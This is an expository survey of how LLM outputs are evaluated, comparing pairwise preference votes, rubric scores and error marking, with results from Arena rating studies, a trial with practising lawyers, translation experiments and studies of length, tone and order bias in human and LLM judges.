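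Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people applied different criteria. In one version of the method, judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the rate of harmful choices from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. The method doesn't require a record of which criterion each worker used.

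### What a tie means

Evaluators also have to decide what a tie means. Counting it as half a win for each model treats it as evidence that the two are equally strong. In the Elo system, a model's rating changes after each vote by K × (result − expected result), where K is a fixed step size. A model with a 100-point lead has an expected result of 0.64. If K is 10, a tie, which counts as 0.5, lowers the leader's rating by 1.4 points and raises its rival's by the same amount.

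If two models tie on a request for the capital of France, that is little evidence that they are equally good, because both can answer it correctly and still be far apart on harder questions. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ties reveal more about the request than about the models. The paper used three sets of votes from Arena: 106,000 on text chatbots, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that interpret images. Ties made up between 30% and 40% of each set.

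They went through each dataset in chronological order, predicting every result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this with four rating systems, including Elo and Bradley–Terry, and compared the usual updates with a version that skipped the update after a tie. Skipping those updates improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and dataset, even though the results to predict still included ties. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. If a tie were good evidence of equal strength, ignoring ties should have made the predictions worse.

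The average relative gain was small, between 0.5% and 3% for each of the four systems. For example, Elo's accuracy on the web-search votes rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. So ties do little harm to the ratings, but they don't seem to help either.

Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the text requests for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. But across all the text votes, models with similar ratings were hardly more likely to tie than models with different ones. The difficulty ratings came from an LLM, and nobody asked the voters why they chose a tie.

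Similar answers may also explain some ties. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that 44% of Arena votes between different versions of the same model were ties, compared with 35% for models from different companies. Ties were also more common between models that worded their answers alike. A voter may therefore choose a tie because the request was easy, the answers were nearly the same or both were bad. Separate options, like the "Both Fail" that Sencar and colleagues gave their scholars, help distinguish some of these reasons.

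### How many expert labels a cheaper judge can save

Even when every comparison has a right verdict, a cheaper judge will get some of them wrong. Evaluators can correct for this by paying an expert to check a sample. For example, they might have an LLM score 100,000 answers, and have both the LLM and an expert score 1,000 others. To the LLM's average score on the 100,000, they then add the average difference on the 1,000 (the expert's score minus the LLM's). This removes the LLM's bias, but having only 1,000 expert scores limits the precision of the correction.

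Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much expert labour this can save. They proved that no unbiased method using such random samples can increase the effective number of expert labels by a factor of more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the expert's. They then proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the expert at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. In that case the factor is at most 2, so the cheaper judge can save at most half of the expert labels, however many verdicts it gives.

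Suppose, for example, that a model gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge is right 90% of the time about both kinds. It correctly rejects 90 of the bad answers but also rejects 90 of the good ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Because the model rarely fails, the judge's errors are as common as the failures it is supposed to find. Here ρ² is 0.39 and the factor is 1.64, so with the judge's verdicts added, 1,000 expert labels are as informative as 1,640 at most.

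A judge can often agree with experts and still have a large bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time could still put a model's score 15 points too high or too low. If that error differs between models, it can change their ranking. In the worst case, the judge marks yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and every model is right wherever the judge is right. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks correct answers as wrong, so the ranking is exactly reversed.

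When the evaluation uses preferences, a model's true score is its win rate according to experts. A judge with 85% agreement then meets the proof's condition only for a model that wins at least 85% of its comparisons, so the proof does not cover most closely matched models. But when Dorner and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench with those of experts, the factor stayed below the limit of 2 for all six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the factor went above 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

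Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. The same mathematics applies to human annotators who are less accurate than the experts they replace. It also assumes that there is a right verdict to check against, and there may not be one when one voter wants detail and another wants brevity.

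### When a rough ranking is good enough

A ranking can be useful even if its assumptions are not strictly true, as long as the errors are small enough for its purpose. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. For each pair of models with enough shared opponents, they compared the direct result with the result implied by the two models' records against those opponents. For models from different companies, the two results agreed almost perfectly on average, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 means that direct results are exactly as lopsided as predicted. More complex formulas that allow for cycles predicted new votes hardly any better. Cycles like the one among accuracy, brevity and warmth are possible, but they seem to have little effect on Arena's totals.

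The predictions were less accurate for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues attribute this to related models sharing most of their quirks, which leaves voters to decide on the few remaining differences. In statistical terms, the errors are not independent. For two versions of the same model, a predicted win rate of 70% should be about 76%. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

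These tests use totals over all voters, so they cannot rule out large groups with opposite tastes. Moondra and colleagues looked for such groups by splitting about 89,000 Arena votes by language. Rankings for individual languages fitted their own votes much better than the overall ranking fitted all the votes. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last of 52 among users writing in Afro-Asiatic languages. The better fit may be partly due to the method, because each ranking was tested on the same votes that produced it, and small groups are easy to fit.

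Another reported advantage of the Bradley–Terry model probably came from a correction for order effects that Qian and colleagues made before fitting it. They had eight small LLM judges compare summaries, and rankings from the Bradley–Terry fit matched human ratings better than rankings from average win probabilities did (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.45). But the judges compared every pair, and in that case the Borda theorem implies that fitting the model and averaging the same probabilities must give the same ranking.

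The model's main advantage is that it can link systems that voters have rarely or never compared directly. The Arena data covered 129 models, which makes 8,256 possible pairs, but only 2,650 of those pairs had at least 50 decisive votes. A single ranking of all 129 therefore requires some formula to fill the gaps.

How much error is acceptable depends on the decision. A company choosing one default model for everybody needs a single ranking, and average win rates are a reasonable place to start. Someone choosing a model for personal use would do better with a short list that covers different tastes. Haghtalab and colleagues designed a ranking for this purpose, which limits how many people can prefer a lower-ranked model to every model near the top.

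The scores are least reliable when a developer compares a new version of a model with the last, because the two are closely related. For example, the scores implied that yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of the 229 decisive votes between them. When there are enough direct votes between two versions, those votes are a better basis for the decision than the gap in scores.

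## Trials of comparison against scores and rubrics

Testing whether comparing answers works better than scoring them requires a standard of quality that doesn't depend on either method. Agreement between judges is a weak standard, because judges can respond to the same superficial feature. Useful outside results are hard to find for open-ended work, since a strong legal brief can lose when the facts are against the client. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore created answers at three intended levels of quality and checked which method put them in the right order.

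### A trial with practising lawyers

Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. One task asks for a rewrite of an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another asks for questions to put to potential jurors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. The researchers told it to make each answer uniformly excellent, good or intermediate in six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. They generated 50 versions for each task at each level, so that one unusually good or bad answer could not decide the result.

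The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level. On half of the tasks, the lawyer scored the three answers with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. The rubric added points for structure, style and substance and subtracted points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material. On the other half, the lawyer compared the answers in all three possible pairs and picked the better one in each; ties were not allowed. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

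| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation for each task is based on all the lawyers' pooled judgments. It is 1 if the three levels come out in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels swap places, and 0 on average for random orders. An average of 0.908 is roughly what would result if 25 tasks came out in the intended order and the other five each had one such swap.

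With six answers per task, comparison would no longer save time. Six answers form 15 pairs, and at these speeds comparing every pair would take as long as scoring all six answers, a little under half an hour. However, these times leave out the work of writing the rubrics, which Harvey had already done.

### How much one vote says

Individual lawyers chose the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time, so about one vote in three went to the lower-level answer. Pooling these unreliable votes still produced a nearly perfect order because there were about 17 votes for each task and pair of levels. If each vote independently has a 66.9% chance of being right, a majority of 17 votes will be right about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons did about that well, putting good above intermediate in 93% of tasks, excellent above good in 83% and excellent above intermediate in 97%.

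Pooling improved the rubric scores much less, and their averages put the higher level first in only 53% to 60% of tasks. Collecting more scores would make each average more stable, but the averages may still rank the answers differently from the intended order, however many lawyers apply the rubric.

The two rank correlations therefore exaggerate the difference for anyone who needs just one opinion. For single judgments, the advantage of comparison was 12.7 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6). That is clear, but a client who asked one lawyer to choose between two drafts would still be taking a considerable risk.

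The lawyers also agreed with each other less than the pooled result suggests. Two lawyers who judged the same task and pair of levels favoured the same level 55.3% of the time, about the same as the 55.7% expected if each independently picked the higher level 66.9% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²). Beyond a general preference for the higher level, the lawyers therefore showed little sign of agreeing about particular tasks. However, they usually saw different versions of the answers, which would have lowered their agreement.

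### Whether the lawyers judged the right thing

The higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Someone who always picked the longer answer, without reading either one, would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly and beaten the lawyers by more than 30 points. A good score in this trial is therefore not enough to show good legal judgment.

Yang and colleagues investigated this by bringing back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than it. The share of votes for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To separate the effect of length (L) from everything else (Q), the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it:

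50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. About two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length, and at equal length the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer about 57% of the time. The estimate for Q is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 13.2.

These figures don't prove that the lawyers were biased towards length. The rewritten answers may have been better as well as longer, since a longer memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one omits. If so, the "excellent" label no longer identifies the better answer, so the intended order is a poor standard for judging either method.

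The results by seniority raise a similar doubt. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience chose the higher level in 74.3% of comparisons, but those with 20 years or more chose it in only 55.7%. If the levels matched what makes legal work good, the senior lawyers should have chosen the higher one at least as often as the less experienced lawyers. The groups had only 14 and seven members, so a few individuals could account for part of the difference.

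Yang and colleagues tried eight LLM judges, and all of them recovered the order of the answers better by comparing them than by using the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher-level answer in 89.0% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. This may be because it is a better judge of legal work, or because it responds more reliably to length.

The design was also limited because one model wrote every answer, and its instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real work is often thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow. When Yang and colleagues mixed strong and weak qualities, GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons (58% against 45%), but no lawyers judged those answers. The safest reading is that lawyers who saw two answers together noticed a difference that they mostly missed when scoring with these rubrics, but it is unclear how much of that difference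 was legal quality.

### The case for and against rubrics

The usual objection to rubrics is that their writers have to think of every criterion in advance. An experienced lawyer may recognise a persuasive argument without being able to list what makes it persuasive, and graders can't give credit for qualities the rubric leaves out. Scores on separate criteria may also not be independent, because a good overall impression can raise all of them.

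The detailed results of the legal trial fit the first objection. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate answers one criterion at a time, the two received the same points in 75.4% of cases, while the excellent answer received more in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 sort 84 items from five of the rubrics. Four-fifths of the items matched one of the six qualities used to create the answers' quality levels, mostly completeness. If an item is about whether a memo mentions a certain clause, a superficial mention and a careful analysis will often receive the same points.

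This is a weakness of these rubrics, and others might do better. Harvey's experts wrote them to assess answers to the tasks, without knowing that anyone would use them to separate these three levels. Some had only two items, which may be enough for a task such as finding the right form for a contested proxy statement but leaves little room to distinguish between two competent answers.

The main argument for rubrics is that other people can check them. For example, GPT-5.4 gave intermediate, good and excellent answers an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points, which is the intended order. But it also deducted an average of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults, which left totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Ignoring the deductions raised the share of tasks in which it scored the excellent answer above the intermediate one from 37% to 83%.

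One possible explanation is that longer answers contain more mistakes. If the mistakes GPT-5.4 counted are real, some clients would be better off with the "intermediate" memo. A lawyer could settle this by checking the listed faults, which a simple vote for one answer over another doesn't provide. This explanation doesn't account for why rubrics did poorly when lawyers used them, because the lawyers' own deductions made little difference to their rankings.

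### LLM judges and answers that only look good

Seeing two answers side by side can make LLM judges less accurate. Jeong and colleagues tested this in 2024 with models that are now old. They used ordinary answers from MT-Bench and 319 deceptive pairs from LLMBar. In each deceptive pair, one answer looks impressive but fails to follow the request. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

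| Judge | Ordinary answers, compared | Ordinary answers, scored | Deceptive pairs, compared | Deceptive pairs, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.7 | 51.6 | 36.1 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.2 | 61.7 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 67.9 | 54.6 | 77.7 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.4 | 52.3 | 85.9 | 87.8 |

Comparison worked better than scoring on ordinary answers but worse on deceptive ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance when it compared deceptive pairs. For GPT-4o, the strongest judge, comparison trailed scoring by only about two points on those pairs, so the problem may be even smaller for current models.

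Jeong and colleagues also read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weakness of the answer it then chose. The researchers therefore had the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the deceptive pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, but lowered it on ordinary answers from 67.2% to 64.1%.

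In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge pairs of answers from MT-Bench, then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewritten answer then won in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the pair, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

They also created pairs of answers for which a tie was the only correct verdict. Each request came with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and both answers followed all three. The judges were told to consider only the formatting, yet they declared a tie in 2% to 7% of comparisons. When they scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases.

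These results do not clearly show that scoring is better than comparison, for two reasons. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the MT-Bench answers, and because it was more capable than the models that wrote them, it may have corrected some mistakes. More importantly, a judge that gives nearly every answer the same score will resist distraction and find many ties, but it will also miss real differences.

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges tend to give similar scores to answers of different quality. They had 12 models score pairs of answers to 5,000 requests, using GPT-4's preferences as the standard. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored GPT-4's choice higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in another 42.5%. On a ten-point scale, some judges gave even the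 answers GPT-4 rejected an average score between 7 and 8.

The scores were also unstable. When Girrbach and colleagues ran each judge ten times on the same answer, the steadiest ones gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. One remedy is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score:

score = Σ i × p(i)

When the possible scores are averaged, weighted by their probabilities, a judge that gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8 produces 7.4 every time. This removes random variation and most ties. Together with a similar method based on the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether an answer is good, it improved average accuracy on pairs by up to five percentage points. Some of the apparent advantage of comparison therefore comes from asking scorers for whole numbers.

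### Putting answers in order and placing them on a scale

A judge can rank answers well and still give scores that are useless for a decision. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, tested the two skills separately on papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. GPT-4o mini read 232 abstracts. In one version it scored each paper from 1 to 10. In another it compared papers in pairs, with an average of ten comparisons per paper, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings.

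Direct scoring and Elo ranked the papers about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.422 and 0.410 with human reviewers' average scores. But when Huang and Zhou set the acceptance threshold at 6, direct scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that the reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4%. Direct scoring rejected so few because GPT-4o mini gave 97% of the papers a score between 6 and 8.

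The researchers then repeated the test on all 11,513 submissions with scores and moved each method's cut-off so that it rejected 59.5% of them, the same share as the reviewers. Moving the cut-off doesn't change any paper's rank. Direct scoring's agreement with the reviewers' decisions, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.004 to 0.112, slightly above Elo's 0.079. Direct scoring needed about a quarter as many calls to the model as Elo.

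Elo's advantage had come from where its scores fell on the scale. The conversion partly guaranteed this, because Huang and Zhou stretched the Elo ratings so that the worst paper received a 1 and the best a 10. The same conversion would put some papers below 6 even in a batch where every paper deserved acceptance. Moving the cut-off has a similar weakness, since a conference would have to know in advance what share of papers to reject.

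GPT-4o mini was still not a good reviewer. Rejecting every paper would have matched more of the human decisions than any of the methods did, and a kappa of 0.112 is far below the 0.341 of a single human reviewer checked against the others. Adjusting the pass mark also wouldn't have fixed the rubrics in the legal trial, because they put the answers in the wrong order. But when a comparison beats scoring on a pass-or-fail decision, it is worth adjusting the pass mark before running more comparisons.

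### Experts who mark errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics, the translation industry's framework for marking errors, gives more detail than a vote or a single score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators apply it to the output of leading systems from the 2020 WMT contest, marking up to five errors per passage. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse.

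Based on the professionals' error marks, all the human translations ranked ahead of all the machine translations in both language pairs. In the contest, by contrast, one of the human translations from English into German had come last of the ten entries, and so had the only human translation rated from Chinese into English.

The contest had used scores for single translations, so this result does not directly test quick preference judgments, though it is sometimes taken as evidence against them. The contest had also used different judges from the error marking, with crowd workers for Chinese and a mix of researchers and translators for German. To help separate the effect of the judges from that of the format, Freitag and colleagues also gave crowd workers and professionals the same simple scale from 0 to 6. The crowd workers put the lowest-ranked human translation from Chinese seventh of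 ten, and the professionals put it second, the same place it had in the error marking. Overall, the professionals' simple scores produced nearly the same ranking as error marking, so much of the reversal came from the judges' expertise.

Error marking also shows what is wrong with a translation. The German machine systems lost about four times as many points for mistranslations as human translators did, while the humans lost more points for adding material that was not in the original. But the method takes a lot of expert labour. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking requires about 950 rated passages per system for German and about 3,700 for Chinese.

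Four years later, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) combined error marking with comparison. Professional translators judged the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. The same three people judged each passage in every format, so differences in expertise could not explain the results.

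Translators marked errors much more consistently when they saw the translations together. When two translations from Chinese contained the same error, translators who saw them separately marked it in the same place in both translations 27% of the time. Showing the translations side by side raised this to 68%, and for German from 45% to 79%. Some of the difference between two separate scores therefore comes from a judge catching a mistake in one answer and missing it in the other, which may have affected the lawyers' rubric scores too.

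Agreement between translators improved less. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were as follows.

| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked in one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Errors marked side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Better translation chosen | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Simply choosing the better translation was barely more reliable than marking errors one translation at a time, but Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less. It also led to the same conclusion about which system was better in nine of the ten pairs tested, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The extra detail from marking errors may not be worth paying for if the only goal is to find the better system. The translators did the single-translation marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so some of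 the improvement could come from practice.

### What practitioners prefer

People who build evaluations don't agree on which method they prefer. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) had 15 IBM employees write instructions for LLM judges, using both methods on three kinds of task. Seven preferred direct assessment, in which the judge picks from a set of described grades, and four preferred comparison. The other four wanted to combine the two or choose according to the task.

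Supporters of comparison liked not having to write a rubric. One said that the qualities of a good summary are too abstract and broad to put in a rubric, and another found it easier to put everything into a single sentence. Supporters of direct assessment wanted more control and a verdict on each answer. One pointed out that if all the outputs are bad, "we would still have some ordering among them", which would not show whether any of them is usable.

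The participants wrote criteria for judging whether an invitation to an office Christmas party was inclusive. Some required it to mention many cultures' holidays, others required it to mention none, and one checked that the suggested gifts cost no more than $40. Asking them only to pick the more inclusive email would have hidden these differences.

The study had 15 participants, all from one company, so the split between seven and four is weak evidence about practitioners in general. Ashktorab and colleagues also measured what people liked when instructing a judge, not which judge was right.

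### Choosing a format for the task

Comparison is a good choice for tasks like drafting a persuasive brief, where the answers are all reasonably competent, the differences are hard to describe in advance and the aim is to pick a winner. Evaluators should collect many votes per pair and check whether one model's answers are consistently longer. If the judges are LLMs, evaluators should also test them on some pairs in which the more attractive answer is wrong.

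Scores suit decisions with a pass mark, such as whether a system is ready for release, if someone has checked the scale against human decisions. A rubric is better when the requirements are known and failing any one of them matters, as in checking an answer against company policy. Marking errors is worthwhile when experts are available and the developers need to know what to fix. Developers comparing two systems should show the experts both outputs together.

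No number of comparisons can show whether both answers are bad. Suppose that a judge always prefers a usable answer to an unusable one and otherwise picks at random. If a share a of model A's answers and a share b of model B's are usable, then

A's win rate = 50% + (a − b) / 2

Model A wins 55% of the time if 95% of its answers and 85% of its rival's are usable. It also wins 55% of the time if only 20% and 10% are usable, although nobody should use either model in that case. Evaluators need a "Both Fail" option or a separate score for each answer to tell these cases apart.

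## Experiments that change the answer, its presentation or the question

In the legal trial, support for the excellent answers fell by 27 percentage points after Claude rewrote the weaker ones to be longer. Such experiments alter one feature of a comparison and check whether the verdicts change. They can show what judges respond to even when nobody knows which answer is better, but only if everything else stays the same, which is hard to ensure with text.

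### Which faults people notice

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied which faults lower people's opinion of an answer. Each request was to summarise a news article, write a product description or explain how to do something, such as make sloe gin. The 900 answers included responses from four models and the reference texts that came with the requests.

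One group of crowdworkers checked the answers for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, opinions or offers beyond a chatbot's abilities, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, the wrong format or length, irrelevant material, factual mistakes, misstatements of the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The annotators saw two answers at a time but scored each one instead of voting for the better one.

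Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual mistakes and misreporting lowered it much less. Four types had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

Factual mistakes may have a low weight because people miss them, rather than because they don't care about them. Anyone can see a refusal, but finding a factual mistake may take a web search, and someone scoring general quality has little reason to do one. The agreement between annotators fits this explanation, as it was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual mistakes, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

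The researchers also planted distractors, which were answers the same model had written to a different request. Annotators rated the distractor below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly marked distractors as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than they did genuine answers. Pairing an answer with the wrong request does not make it less true, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators formed a general impression first and that it influenced their ratings on every criterion.

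### Confident answers get less scrutiny

In a second experiment, the same researchers changed the tone of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or technical language. Crowdworkers again marked errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked some answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, that were marked as containing a factual mistake.

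| Tone the model was told to use | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple words | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex, technical language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

As the tone became more confident, crowdworkers found fewer mistakes and the researchers found more. In authoritative answers, crowdworkers reported mistakes about a tenth as often as the researchers did. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, so the difference between their rates of 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers and may be chance. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is too large to be chance. Whether the language was simple or technical made little difference to how many mistakes the crowdworkers reported.

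Answers that people considered more assertive received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Answers written under an instruction to be cautious scored worst, but the instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which would lower scores by itself.

Having annotators check an answer for errors before they score it may make facts count for more. Annotators who had just done this check gave overall scores that reflected the errors more closely than the scores of people who had not.

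### Planted mistakes against short answers

Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023) used actual comparisons and controlled the mistakes directly. They had GPT-4 write one correct answer and five flawed ones to each of 40 general questions, and edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 left out the required errors. For a question about coping with stress, the version with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a blend of flute-playing and yoga. Other versions had correct facts but the grammar or spelling of someone learning English. Every version came in two lengths, about 100 and 50 words.

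Crowdworkers compared all 12 versions with each other in both orders, which took 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, and 20 experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of them. Wu and Aji reported the results as Elo ratings, which the table converts into expected win rates.

| Expected result | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
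| Long correct answer beats long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| Long answer with major errors beats short correct answer | 58% | 31% | 21% |
| Long answer with several minor errors beats short correct answer | 59% | 49% | 65% |
| Long answer with major errors beats long correct answer with bad grammar | 51% | 22% | 63% |

For the crowdworkers, an extra 50 words outweighed about three major errors. GPT-4 chose correct, well-written answers over ones with major errors, but it chose answers with major errors over ones with bad grammar. The experts came closest to judging answers on accuracy first, although the ratings are rough because only 200 comparisons were spread over 66 pairings.

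Choosing a longer answer over a shorter one can be reasonable. GPT-4's prompt listed the level of detail as a criterion, and a 50-word answer may leave out something useful. These reasons could excuse preferring a long answer that contains an invented name, but they hardly excuse preferring one that recommends ten cups of coffee.

When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, GPT-4 became a better judge. Overall, it had rated long answers with minor errors 110 Elo points above short correct ones, but on accuracy alone it rated them 165 points below. The crowdworkers improved little. Even on accuracy, they rated short correct answers only 8 points above short answers with major errors.

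Both experiments used answers from 2023, and current models make fewer and subtler mistakes. Later work supports the finding about length more clearly than the one about facts. The lawyers in the 2026 trial also moved towards longer answers, though their longer answers may have been better. The later evidence on facts and tone comes mostly from LLM judges. Tripathi et al. (2025) found that rewriting a losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering often made it win. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that LLM judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

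### Facts about the person asking

Even a careful judge sometimes cannot tell which of two answers is better, because the request leaves out information the choice depends on. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Is coffee good for you?" Suppose answer A describes coffee's antioxidants and its effect on alertness, while answer B warns that caffeine can raise blood pressure and suggests a limit. A healthy reader might find A more useful and B needlessly worrying, but a reader with high blood pressure would need the warning in B.

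If 70 of 100 judges imagine that the person asking is healthy, A might win 70% of the votes. If all the judges then learn that the person has high blood pressure, B could win nearly every vote with both answers unchanged. The original 70% would have measured how many judges imagined a healthy person. This is an example of the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues described.

Malaviya and colleagues looked at 3,580 requests from five collections, including Arena, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. GPT-4o labelled 76% of them open-ended, meaning they allow several different detailed answers, and 18% incomplete. An open-ended request is not necessarily missing anything, so the researchers also asked three models which requests needed more context. All three models judged that 1,881 did, a little over half.

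For each of these requests, the models wrote follow-up questions with possible replies, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". In a sample of 154 requests, human checkers considered about 76% of the questions important. The researchers then ran comparisons in three ways: without context, with context for the judges only, and with context for both the judges and the models writing the answers.

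The second version uses the same answers as the first, so it isolates the effect of the judge's knowledge. The table shows the percentage of requests each model won by majority vote; the rest were ties.

| Models compared | People, no context | People, context | LLM judges, no context | LLM judges, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 |
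| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 47 / 47 | 45 / 55 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 |

The LLM judges changed their preferred model in all three pairs, one of which had started almost level, but people did not change theirs in any. When the models also received the context and wrote new answers, people switched from Gemini to GPT-4o and from Jamba to Gemma. Those reversals reflect how well each model adapts to a user as well as what the judges knew.

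Context also raised agreement, which the researchers measured as the average share of judges who sided with the majority, by 3 to 11 percentage points among LLM judges and 3 to 9 among people. The gains among people are less certain, since only one of the six was statistically significant. Without context, people's agreement was between 66% and 71%, close to the roughly 69% expected if three people chose at random and each picked a tie one time in ten.

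The context may have worked partly as a checklist. Each request came with an average of about nine follow-up questions, and the human annotators had to check both answers against every question before choosing. LLM judges almost stopped declaring ties once they had the list, perhaps because one answer nearly always met more of the conditions. The share of judges' reasons that concerned surface qualities such as style, tone and length also fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. However, GPT-4o sorted those reasons, and people's explanations may not match what swayed them.

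The models invented the added context, so it does not reveal what the original user wanted. For a real evaluation of a health assistant, developers would need to know how many of its users have conditions like high blood pressure.

### Swapping the order

The order of the answers is the easiest thing to change, because swapping them leaves their wording intact. If a judge picks the first answer both before and after the swap, either the order determined its choice or the judge is so unsure that its choices would vary even if the order stayed the same.

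Shi, Ma and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges*, use three measures. Repetition stability is how often a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt. Position consistency is how often it picks the same answer after the two answers swap positions. Preference fairness is whether its inconsistent verdicts lean towards one position. If a judge changes its pick after the swap on 12% of pairs, choosing the first position both times in half of them and the second position both times in the other half, it is unreliable but gives neither position an advantage.

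The July 2026 audit *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) swapped the order of the two answers in each of the 419 pairs of LLMBar, which includes many attractive wrong answers. The weakest judge, a small Qwen model, changed 32% of its verdicts. Four versions of MiniMax, a much stronger model, changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts, but all of them changed some.

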